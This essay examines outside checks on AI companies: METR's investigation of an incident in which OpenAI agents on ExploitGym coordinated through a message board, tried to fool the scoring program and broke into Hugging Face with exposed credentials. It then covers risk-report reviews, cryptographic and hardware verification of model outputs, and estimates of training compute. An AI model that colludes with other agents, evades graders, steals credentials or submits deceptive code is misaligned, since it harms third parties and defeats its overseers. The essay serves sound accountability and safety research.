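The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden string of characters, called a flag, as proof. An estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks cannot be solved in the intended way, which the developers had not planned.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but on 8 July some of them, most of which had impossible tasks, found a way to leave messages for one another. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they believed the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject any improperly obtained flag, so they began looking for ways to fool it.

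On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The agents hoped to find records on Hugging Face of other ExploitGym runs that would show how the scoring worked. The break-in began the next day and involved about 700 agents. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the main motive was to understand the scoring program, not to steal answers. OpenAI had never switched on the check that the agents were trying to get around, so the flags the agents already had would have passed.

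About 95% of the agents involved ran on an experimental model that OpenAI calls the "highly-persistent internal model", and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and were generally inclined to help their peers.

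The evaluators learned a lot in six days, and much of it is relevant to deciding who is to blame. For example, the finding about impossible tasks suggests that a faulty benchmark pushed the agents towards cheating. This does not excuse the company that ran the benchmark, but a regulator can conclude from it that checking test tasks in advance could prevent some incidents.

### How complete were the records?

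On their first two visits, the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. They could use these to study how the attack unfolded but not to estimate what share of agents joined it, because an agent that stayed out would probably not be included. After the researchers pointed out gaps, OpenAI searched for every ExploitGym transcript that mentioned the message board and gave them 1,196, some of which they already had. In all, they reviewed about 1,300 transcripts.

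The larger set also helped the researchers correct a misunderstanding. They had thought a recurring word in the messages was the name of a phase in the agents' project. On the third visit, they learned that it was the name of an agent that had been assigning work to hundreds of others.

The researchers checked for missing transcripts by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the action that had posted each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. Because many transcripts had lost small pieces, the set captured a bit over 90% of what the agents did there. A sample of 100 can't support a much stronger claim. Even if the researchers had traced all 100 messages, up to about 3% of the messages on the board could still be untraceable, by the rule of three.

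This check is like comparing a lender's list of loans with the total in its audited accounts, except that OpenAI supplied both records and the researchers could not search its systems themselves. Their one source from outside the company was Hugging Face, which reported that it cut off the intruders on 13 July. The transcripts match that report.

At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained false entries that agents had created. This is a minimum because the automated search used to count them missed some cases. The false entries the researchers found were all small, obvious experiments. They looked for subtler falsification and found none, but they acknowledge that successful tampering might leave no trace. They reasonably infer that such tampering is unlikely, because they would have expected to see some moderately skilled attempts as well.

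### AI agents as analysts

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words). If the average was five million tokens, or roughly 3.75 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 250 hours to read one transcript and more than 160 years of full-time work to read all 1,300. The researchers therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI.

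The analysing agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. They produced more than a thousand pages, much of it hard to follow. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysing agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the analysing agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

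Wijk and colleagues did not catch the model lying, but they are not confident that they would have. They checked what they could by hand and acknowledge that they often had to rely on the model's judgement. The totals are fairly safe from this problem, because a program can count messages without understanding them. The account of the agents' motives is less safe, because it rests on passages that an AI system chose and summarised.

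The researchers also could not query the main model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was probably a wise precaution, but it ruled out the obvious experiment of giving the model the same task again with one change, such as a solvable problem instead of an impossible one.

### The argument over independence

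METR took no payment from OpenAI, but *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) questions its independence from AI companies in general. The article responds to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to embed evaluators such as METR in AI companies, somewhat as government supervisors work inside banks. SE Gyges objects that METR has about 35 employees, accepts valuable free credits, and has social ties to AI companies' staff, which METR itself discloses. METR's access also depends on the company's goodwill, whereas a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

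The essay is about Anthropic, and some of its evidence concerns personal and financial links that don't apply to OpenAI. Its objection about authority does apply, because OpenAI invited the researchers, decided when they could return and chose which data to hand over. The researchers' independence was mixed by Bogen's measure, which considers who chooses the systems, sets the questions and controls publication. They proposed most of the questions and wrote the conclusions, but OpenAI set the limits and could make redactions.

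Wijk and colleagues address part of this criticism. They write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions. They also think the exercise set an excellent precedent, because OpenAI let them in during its own investigation, answered their questions and supplied more data when they asked.

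The researchers were candid about their concern over future access, and their report contains plenty that embarrasses OpenAI, but a reader can't tell which sentences would have been blunter without that concern. The larger problem is that the researchers didn't ask whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, and completely honest answers to their seven questions could leave that unknown. OpenAI also gave access voluntarily, so the next company can offer two days, fewer transcripts and no second visit.

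### What a prosecutor would still need

A prosecutor can use a report like this to decide where to look, but it would not prove a crime on its own. In an American trial, a written report offered to prove that its contents are true is usually hearsay, a statement made outside court by someone the other side cannot cross-examine. The authors would therefore have to testify, and the judge would probably ask how often their AI analysts made mistakes. They could not give an error rate unless people had checked a random sample of the AI's work.

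The prosecutor would also need the original records, or copies that someone can prove are exact. The usual method is to calculate a hash when the file is copied. A hash is a short string of characters that changes if anybody alters the file. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 902(14), a qualified person can then certify in writing that the copy matches. A chain of custody, a record of who held the evidence and when, shows that nobody had an opportunity to change it afterwards.

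A hash can't reveal changes made before the copying. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. It says that by 19 July agents had obtained administrator permissions on the system that held the board, so they could probably have edited or deleted messages. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that the agents did so to any important extent, but had no transcripts from those days. A prosecutor would want backups from before 19 July, and server logs from Hugging Face to compare with OpenAI's records.

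OpenAI told the researchers that the transcripts were unredacted, and the researchers saw no sign of redaction. For a trial, the employee who ran the search would need to confirm this under oath and explain how the search worked. A court could also order the company to preserve the deactivated model so that experts for both sides could test it under supervision.

None of this would show what people at OpenAI knew. The researchers studied the agents' reasoning, but a criminal charge or a civil claim like California's, which alleges that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack, depends on what the company's staff knew or should have known. According to the report, several OpenAI researchers said in interviews that the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. An investigator could find out who those researchers were, what they had seen by the end of June and whom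 they had told. The private report, with its 100 or more extracts, is also worth subpoenaing, because an agreement between METR and OpenAI about publication does not normally protect a document from subpoena.

### Two reviews of Anthropic

METR also published reviews of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. These reviews cover risks and the pace of research rather than a single event, so they depend more on the evaluators' judgement.

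In August 2026 Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), a long assessment of the dangers from its own models. According to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The report's contents list outlines its argument as a series of claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm if the company was wrong.

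Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed in October that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's training and safeguards, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

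If Anthropic is right that its training works, the risk could stay low in a more capable model. The reviewers instead attributed the low risk to the model's limited ability, a reason that will stop applying as models improve. On their account, each new model needs a new assessment, and Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. An official who read only that METR "agreed with Anthropic" would not know that their reasons differed or that the low rating might not hold for later models.

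The outside evaluators did a light review, working only from the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic reviewed their text and could have vetoed its publication or redacted any part of it. The company made no redactions, and the evaluators did not change their conclusions during its review.

METR's second project, on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, went much deeper. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half METR staff worked on it full-time for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

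METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate rested mainly on Anthropic's version of a public index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this substantially uncertain.

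According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, so the public cannot see most of the basis for these judgements. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a better reason than most, because publishing a document that shows how to do AI research twice as fast could help competitors do the same and increase the danger that METR was assessing. But a company that simply wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason.

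The table compares the terms of these projects with those of an earlier one, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

| Project | What the company could remove | What METR disclosed about removals |
|---|---|---|
| Risks from AI agents at four companies, spring 2026 | Non-public information | Nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text says so |
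| Hugging Face attack, August 2026 | Any non-public information except the general scope and terms | Nothing else important, except where the text says so |
| Anthropic's misalignment rating, October 2026 | Any part, or the whole review | No redactions |
| Acceleration of research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Any non-public information | A majority of the most informative evidence |

The written terms of a review are a poor predictor of what the public gets to see. Anthropic had the greatest power over the October review but removed nothing, probably because the reviewers had seen only one document and had few secrets to reveal. The evaluators with the deepest access had the most evidence removed.

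METR has also tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and in October 2026 it published an account of the system's weaknesses.

### Reading a conclusion without its evidence

An evaluator who has seen the private evidence can tell readers whether the public version gives the right impression. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic described AI's boost to its research as significant but less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company added that the overall figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

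The public statement was true on that indicator, since 1.97 is less than 2. But no measurement in the assessment is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and the difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2. The company reaches it when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed this early-warning threshold. METR could not have revealed the difference between the public and private versions without access to the private one.

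Readers who have not seen the evidence can still check whether the conclusion follows from the unredacted figures, whether the evaluator reports results that point the other way, such as the 1.4, and whether it says which findings depend on redacted material. METR did this last part with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can also check whether an informed reader reaches the same view from the public text. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project and had not seen the unredacted report, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold. Anthropic had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models.

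But readers can't check whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusion, or whether a different evaluator would have read it the same way. This is a serious gap because METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers also can't tell whether the company withheld something from the evaluator too. In the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues judged Anthropic's monitoring weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples the company had left out of its public report. Readers have to accept or reject that judgement without seeing the examples.

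People also tend to make a judgement sound more exact when they repeat it. METR wrote that it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were nearer 1.3 or 3. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) labels that range "CI" (confidence interval). The calculated interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and it applied only to the benchmark scores. A court that received the second-hand version could mistake METR's informed guess for a statistical result.

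*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) takes the objection further. It argues that companies do not yet make standard claims about the risk of losing control of AI that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure that risk. If the evidence stays private, other specialists can't debate it and develop better methods, however honest the evaluator is. This seems right for the long term, but a regulator who has to decide this year can get round part of the problem by legally demanding the unredacted report, which does not require METR or Anthropic to agree to publish it.

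Outside review has led companies to correct their work. In May, a review by METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR then issued an updated review that took account of planned changes to the report.

Preparing for an outside evaluation can itself expose errors. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its Claude models got into real computer systems during security tests, and in July it disclosed three. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, it came across a set that the search had missed and found a fourth case in them, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. The original count of three was an honest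 mistake, and anyone who repeated the same search on the same files would have got the same count.

### Joint tests by government institutes

Government bodies that test AI models do not need to please the companies, but they differ greatly in what they can do on their own. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines three exercises in which an international network of AI safety institutes tested models together, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. It records what each of the ten member institutes did, as far as published documents show.

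Their framework separates two kinds of authority. Design authority is the power to decide what a test covers and how to score it. Infrastructure authority is control over the resources a test needs, such as computers, data, money and access to the models. They call an evaluator independent only if it can use its own judgement and publish without undue influence, can run and repeat its tests, and can keep doing so over time.

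In all three exercises, the institutes that led the work also ran the models and built the analysis tools. In the February 2025 multilingual tests, for example, Singapore ran every test for ten languages on its own platform and wrote the guide for marking the answers. Australia ran independent tests in both later exercises. France, South Korea and the European Union's AI Office ran some in the July exercise, which tested AI agents.

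There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three. Kenya's institute marked answers in Kiswahili in February. In July it also wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, but the leading institutes ran those tasks and scored them with their own instruments. Canada, a wealthy country, did similar work on Cantonese and Farsi, so national wealth doesn't fully explain the pattern. The documents don't show whether either country wanted a larger role.

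The division of work affected how far anyone could rely on the results. In the July exercise, the automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues can't show that the division of authority caused this, but the people best able to notice errors in Kiswahili had little control over the scoring. A Kenyan regulator who wanted to use the Kiswahili results against a company would have to ask another government for the records and someone to explain them. The documents also don't show whether Kenya could have repeated the test.

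Adan and colleagues found a similar pattern in twelve African evaluation projects. Evaluators who designed a test but depended on others to run it had partial independence at most. That is partly true by definition, since the framework counts the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. More usefully, they found that expensive equipment was not always the obstacle. One study used fetal scans from hospitals in five African countries and ran on a single consumer-grade graphics chip, but no African institution designed the study or analysed the results.

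The researchers at OpenAI proposed most of the questions and carried out the analysis, but they worked on OpenAI's premises, with its data and computing credits. In that respect, their position was closer to Kenya's than to Singapore's. They could not repeat some of their early experiments on the full set of transcripts before the third visit ended, so parts of the published report rest on the smaller set. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint test get direct access to the models, lead at least one part of the work and have the right to publish. The equivalent for an investigation at a company would be a right to return and rerun the analysis after others have criticized the report.

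## Can a number be checked without opening the system?

METR could check figures at OpenAI and Anthropic only because both companies let its staff see confidential material. A company that wants to keep its model secret can instead support a test score by publishing a cryptographic proof with it, or by running the test on a protected chip that signs the result. Outsiders can also estimate some quantities, especially training compute, without the company's help, using evidence such as chip sales and electricity use.

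*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that the most advanced commercial models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, so their owners strictly control access to the weights. Evaluators also keep their test items secret.

### A proof attached to a score

Customers who don't want to take a developer's benchmark result on trust usually have to rerun the benchmark, which is expensive or impossible for most of them. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers attach a proof to the result instead. The proof shows that a model with fixed, private weights achieves a stated accuracy or fairness score on public test inputs. The maker of the clinics' message-flagging program could produce one as follows.

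1. The company publishes a commitment, a short string calculated from all the model's weights. Nobody can work back from the string to the weights, and if the company changes even one weight, the string no longer matches.
2. An outsider publishes 1,000 test messages and an answer key. Waiting until after the commitment prevents the company from training the committed model on them.
3. The company runs the model on every message and calculates the score.
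4. The company publishes the score and the proof. Anyone can check the proof against the commitment, the messages and the score, without seeing the weights.

It may seem strange that a small file can vouch for trillions of calculations. A simpler check, from the 1970s, gives the idea. Language models spend most of their effort multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose the company claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns. Repeating the work takes about a trillion multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random column of numbers, r, and test whether

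A × (B × r) = C × r,

which takes about 300 million. If C is wrong anywhere, the two sides match only when the random numbers happen to cancel the error. If there are about two billion possible values for each number in r, and the arithmetic wraps around at a suitable prime number, the chance of that is at most one in two billion.

Modern proof systems apply related random checks to the whole calculation, and use commitments so that the checker doesn't need A and B. A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing about the weights except that the claim is true. The "zkSNARKs" in the title of South and colleagues' paper are short zero-knowledge proofs that a checker can verify without exchanging messages with the company.

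A proof of this kind prevents the trick that Goyal and colleagues simulated, in which a company reports the answer to a different input. The proof ties each answer to its input, so a company that swapped two answers could not produce a valid proof.

### From 13 billion parameters to 400 billion

For years, the computation they required limited these proofs to fairly small models. According to Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, the zkLLM system of 2024 handled language models of up to 13 billion parameters and took up to 15 minutes for each inference (one run of the model). *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) then presented ZK-DeepSeek, a provable version of the Chinese model DeepSeek. ZK-DeepSeek splits the calculation into pieces and merges their proofs into one.

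Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, which Anthropic built with academic collaborators. They tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and is one of the largest models whose inference anyone has proved. The only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

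FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second on a single Nvidia H100 chip, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. The company must also prepare the commitment once per model, which takes about 39 minutes. Proving took about 72 times as much chip time as running the model normally, and about 94 times at the heaviest load in the tests.

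An overhead of 72 times would be ruinous for a company that had to prove every reply to every customer, but it is affordable for a test. If each of the 1,000 clinic messages fills a whole request, one chip can prove them all in

1,000 × 1,024 ÷ 110 ≈ 9,300 seconds,

or about two and a half hours. Even the 300,000 summaries needed to test Pieces' advertised error rate would take one chip only about a month. Clinicians would still have to spend 25,000 hours reading them, because the proof shows which summary the model wrote and not whether it is right.

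### What FlashProve proves about a reply

By default, a FlashProve proof covers one token, the one the model ranks as most likely to come next. That is enough for a program that outputs "urgent" or "routine" as a single token, but not for a summary. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but applies a looser standard than requiring each to be the model's first choice. Solberg also notes that FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and that a reply somebody has cut short will still pass. If a chatbot's answer ended with a safety warning, the company could remove the warning and still have a valid proof of the rest.

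A larger problem is that the proof covers a stand-in for the product. AI chips round their results, and the rounding can vary with the order of the calculations or the number of customer requests the chip is handling. A proof needs a calculation that always gives the same result, so FlashProve replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. On two sets of text, this version's top-ranked token differed from the ordinary model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions.

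Such differences may barely change a test score. Solberg's own system, Sable, also uses whole numbers, and its versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on a general-knowledge and a school-mathematics benchmark. An official can ignore an error of that size when checking whether a tool advertised as 98% accurate is really 53% accurate, but not when checking whether it is really 97% accurate.

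Solberg's answer is to serve customers the whole-number version, so that the proof covers what they get. On one chip, Sable's version of a 32-billion-parameter model wrote text about as fast as a common compressed version when handling one request, and 79% as fast when handling 32 at once. Sable proves a whole reply, including the random choices and where the model stops. A request of 4,096 tokens takes 92.5 seconds and costs about 6 cents.

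However, Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights, so a company could not use Sable for a test of 300,000 items without revealing them. For now, Sable suits models whose weights are already public, and auditors who can handle proofs of more than 100 megabytes.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a method that sacrifices even more secrecy for speed. zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. This method commits to the calculation in about 6 milliseconds, then reveals the values along a path through the network. The checker sees some of the weights, and a single path leaves most of the calculation unexamined.

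*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids the stand-in by letting the company run its normal software. The system records the calculation, then proves randomly chosen pieces of it to within the rounding error that chips produce in an honest run. If half of the work is bad, the chance that 105 checks miss all of it is about 1 in 10^32, but if only 1% is bad, the chance is about 35%. Song states that the default settings guarantee only that less than half of the work is bad. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the work takes more than six times as many checks. Song has proved full replies from a model of 0.6 billion parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards, but not yet from a closed model of 30 billion or more.

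An official also has to trust the checking software. FlashProve has two independent checking programs, one fast and one slow, which gave the same result on every test proof. Its designers proved the protocol's main security properties in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs. But Anthropic presents the work as "intermediate progress" and, as Pogorelec reports, does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all describe the same system. Somebody still has to compare them by hand. Officials should have someone outside Anthropic do this, since Anthropic is one of the companies they would want to check, and the public code makes it possible.

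### Hardware that signs the result

Some chips have a protected area, known as a trusted execution environment, that is meant to keep out even the machine's owner. When a program starts there, the chip calculates a hash of it and signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. This is called attestation. Anyone can use the manufacturer's public key to confirm that a genuine chip ran exactly that program.

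Schnabl and colleagues proposed using this for AI tests in *Attestable Audits* (2025) and built a prototype that tested Meta's Llama 3.1. The company and the evaluator first agree on a test program, and both read its code. The company then sends its weights and the evaluator sends the test items, both encrypted so that only the protected area can decrypt them. The program runs the test, and the chip signs the score together with hashes of the program, the weights and the items. The company never sees the items, so the evaluator can reuse them. With a FlashProve proof, the company has to see the items to run them.

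Protected hardware also slows the system much less. Song cites measurements by Cai and colleagues (2025) on an H100 chip, where protection reduced the amount of work done by 2.9% when the chip handled 64 requests at once and by 15.4% when it handled one.

| | Cryptographic proof (FlashProve) | Protected hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost | 72 to 94 times the normal chip time | 3% to 15% less work done |
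| What the test runs on | A whole-number stand-in for the model | The model as sold |
| Who sees the test items | The company | Only the agreed program |
| What a checker must trust | The cryptography and the checking software | The manufacturer's keys, the chip's built-in software and its resistance to tampering |

The last row shows the weak point of protected hardware. A leaked manufacturer's key would let someone sign results for tests that never took place. Someone could also spy on the chip by measuring its power use or timing. The company being tested has the best opportunity to tamper with the machine, which is usually in its own building. A regulator could reduce that risk by running the test in a neutral data centre. Song adds that the method works only on particular chips, which don't include Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. A company that serves its model on those would have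 to move it to other hardware for the test.

A signature also covers the program, but it does not show that the program is correct. If the agreed program contained a line that always reported 98%, a genuine chip would sign that result. The evaluator therefore has to read the code carefully, but only once, because any later change to the code would change the hash.

For most regulators, protected hardware is the better choice today because it tests the real product and costs little. A proof makes more sense when the chip's manufacturer or the owner of the building has a stake in the result, or when a court may need to check the result years later without relying on anyone's keys.

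### A correct score for the wrong model

Neither method shows that a test was good. If the clinics' company counted only chest pain as urgent, it could still obtain a valid proof of its 98% figure. It could also publish only the proof of its best result, unless a regulator required it to register each commitment before testing and report every score.

The committed model may not be the one that clinics use. Checking this takes a separate proof about real replies, but a sample is enough. The company could log a commitment to each reply as it sends it, before it knows which ones the regulator will pick. If the regulator picks 300 at random and the company proves that the committed model produced them all, probably fewer than about 1% of the logged replies came from another model. Song suggests a similar scheme. Proving a reply took about 103 times as long as generating it, so proving 1% of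 replies would roughly double the computing bill. Statistical tests for substituted models cost far less, but they sometimes miss a substitution or flag an honest service.

Constantin reports that Anthropic sees a related use for regulators, who could check that a company's chips are serving only approved models. Besides a proof for each approved reply, the regulator would need to know how many chips the company has and account for their time, because an unapproved model could be running on other chips.

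Even a proof that covers the right commitment does not show what the committed model contains. Song cites the "Hollow-LLM" attack, which Gong, Liu and Li described in 2026. They showed that a company could fill most of an apparently huge model with zeros or other trivial weights. The proof would correctly confirm that the replies came from the committed weights, but the model would do far less work than its size suggests. This could deceive a customer who was paying for a model of a certain size, or a regulator who used size as a sign of danger. It would not falsify a test score, because the score would still reflect the hollow model's actual performance.

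The model is also only one part of a product. Song notes that FlashProve doesn't cover the hidden instructions that companies add to a customer's request. If the clinics' company told the model to flag anything doubtful during the test but to flag less in ordinary use, the weights and the commitment would be the same in both cases. A test on protected hardware can include those instructions in the agreed program, but the company must then use the same ones afterwards. Gaps like these help explain why Brundage and colleagues think the level of auditing that would rule out serious deception is not yet feasible.

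### Estimating training compute from outside

Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute, unlike its test scores, without any proof from the company. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), called compute the most suitable measure for deciding which general-purpose models deserve a regulator's attention. It tends to rise with a model's abilities and risks, regulators can express it as a number, the company knows it roughly before training begins, and outsiders can verify it to some extent. Heim and Koessler also called it an imperfect guide to risk and said it should prompt closer examination, not determine which safeguards a model needs.

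Lawmakers have set thresholds based on the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

An outsider can estimate the total by multiplying four numbers:

operations = chips × seconds × peak speed of a chip × utilisation.

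Utilisation is the fraction of the peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Suppose satellite pictures and sales records suggest that an invented company trained a model on 20,000 H100 chips for 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If utilisation was 40%, the total is

20,000 × 7,800,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25.

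Every number except the peak speed is partly a guess. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| If in fact | The total was |
|---|---|
| Every assumption is right | 6.2 × 10^25 |
| Utilisation was 30% | 4.7 × 10^25 |
| The chips spent half of the 90 days on other work | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| The company used faster 8-bit arithmetic, at the same utilisation | 12.4 × 10^25 |

All four totals are above the European threshold, so a European regulator could act on the estimate despite the errors. Only the last is above California's threshold of 10^26, and satellite images can't show which arithmetic the company used. An estimate has to be more accurate the closer it is to the legal limit.

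Outsiders who know a model's size can cross-check its training compute with a second formula. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training text. But many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token. Llama 4 Maverick uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion, so putting the full size into the formula would overestimate the compute by a factor of about 24.

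Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that public estimates of the training compute for the company's models had typically been too high. He said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to recent gains in ability. This may explain part of the error, since anyone who estimates compute from a model's ability will overestimate it when better algorithms achieve the same ability with less compute.

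If Kaplan's count follows the legal definition, which includes later fine-tuning, some of the most capable models in the world fall below California's threshold. That weakens the case for relying on compute alone to find dangerous models. The threshold also gives a company a reason to report a low figure, and Kaplan's count comes from the company itself. A regulator with legal powers could check it against the logs of the software that assigns jobs to chips. If the company rents its chips, the regulator could also demand invoices written by the chips' owner. Both records would show how long the chips ran, but an engineer would still have to work out which jobs belonged to which model.

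Cryptographic proofs can't yet replace those records. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a zero-knowledge system for proving training, took 130.6 seconds to prove the operations it covers for 512 tokens on a 13-billion-parameter model. Proving a trillion tokens sequentially at that speed would take about 8,000 years. A usable version would have to limit its proofs to a small random sample of the training.

### OpenAI's pretraining losses

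In November 2026, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI published a record of how well its successive base models predict text they have not seen, in this case the company's own computer code. (A base model is one that has finished the first stage of training, called pretraining.) The measure is called loss. If the model gave the correct next token a probability of p₁ the first time, p₂ the second time and so on, the loss over n tokens is

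loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n.

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 50% has a loss of about 0.69. At 80%, the loss falls to about 0.22.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (METR, 2026) used the published record to calculate that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from a model's size and training data, would instead suggest a slowdown. The sevenfold figure is the later rate of decline divided by the earlier one, so anyone with the record can repeat the calculation, move the dividing date and see how much the answer changes.

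But nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the measurements, because the models and the code are private. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI scored every model on the same files, whether it left some models out, or whether near-copies of the test code got into the newer models' training data. If AI systems wrote some of the test code, newer models might also predict it better because they write in a similar style. Any of these could make the recent fall exaggerate the improvement in the models' general ability.

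OpenAI could settle some of these doubts without releasing the models or test files, because a loss can be checked like any other score. It could cryptographically commit to each old model and to the test files, then run the models on those files on protected hardware, using a program that METR had read. The signed results would show that each loss came from the stated model and that the files had not changed. Someone would still have to search the training data to find out whether the test files had leaked into it.

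## Who should do the checking, and who checks them?

A chip can sign a test result, but somebody still has to choose the test, read the program and decide what the score means. Government evaluators, private auditors, the company's own evaluators or researchers with no tie to the company could do this. The company being examined usually pays private auditors, but a common fund could pay them instead.

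| Checker | Access | Expertise | Independence | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government evaluators | Deep, if a law compels it | Uneven between countries | High, but open to political pressure | Limited by confidentiality rules |
| Private auditors, paid by the company | Whatever the contract allows | Can be high | Weak, because the company can hire someone else next time | Set by the contract |
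| Private auditors, paid from a common fund | Whatever the fund's rules or the law require | Can be high | Stronger | Set by the fund's rules or the law |
| Evaluators embedded in the company | Potentially the deepest | Can be high | Weak, if the company can end the arrangement | In dispute |
| Unaffiliated researchers | Usually black-box | Uneven | High | Almost complete, at some legal risk |

A company controls access to its own systems, so the checkers with the most access usually depend heavily on the company. A government can avoid that dependence by compelling access, but not always in practice. Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside contractor to retrieve data from its own system, and failed to give the state's Auditor General complete and timely records. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues cite the case in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent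 Verification Organizations* (2026) as a reason to make developers share information even when the audit is of one of their customers.

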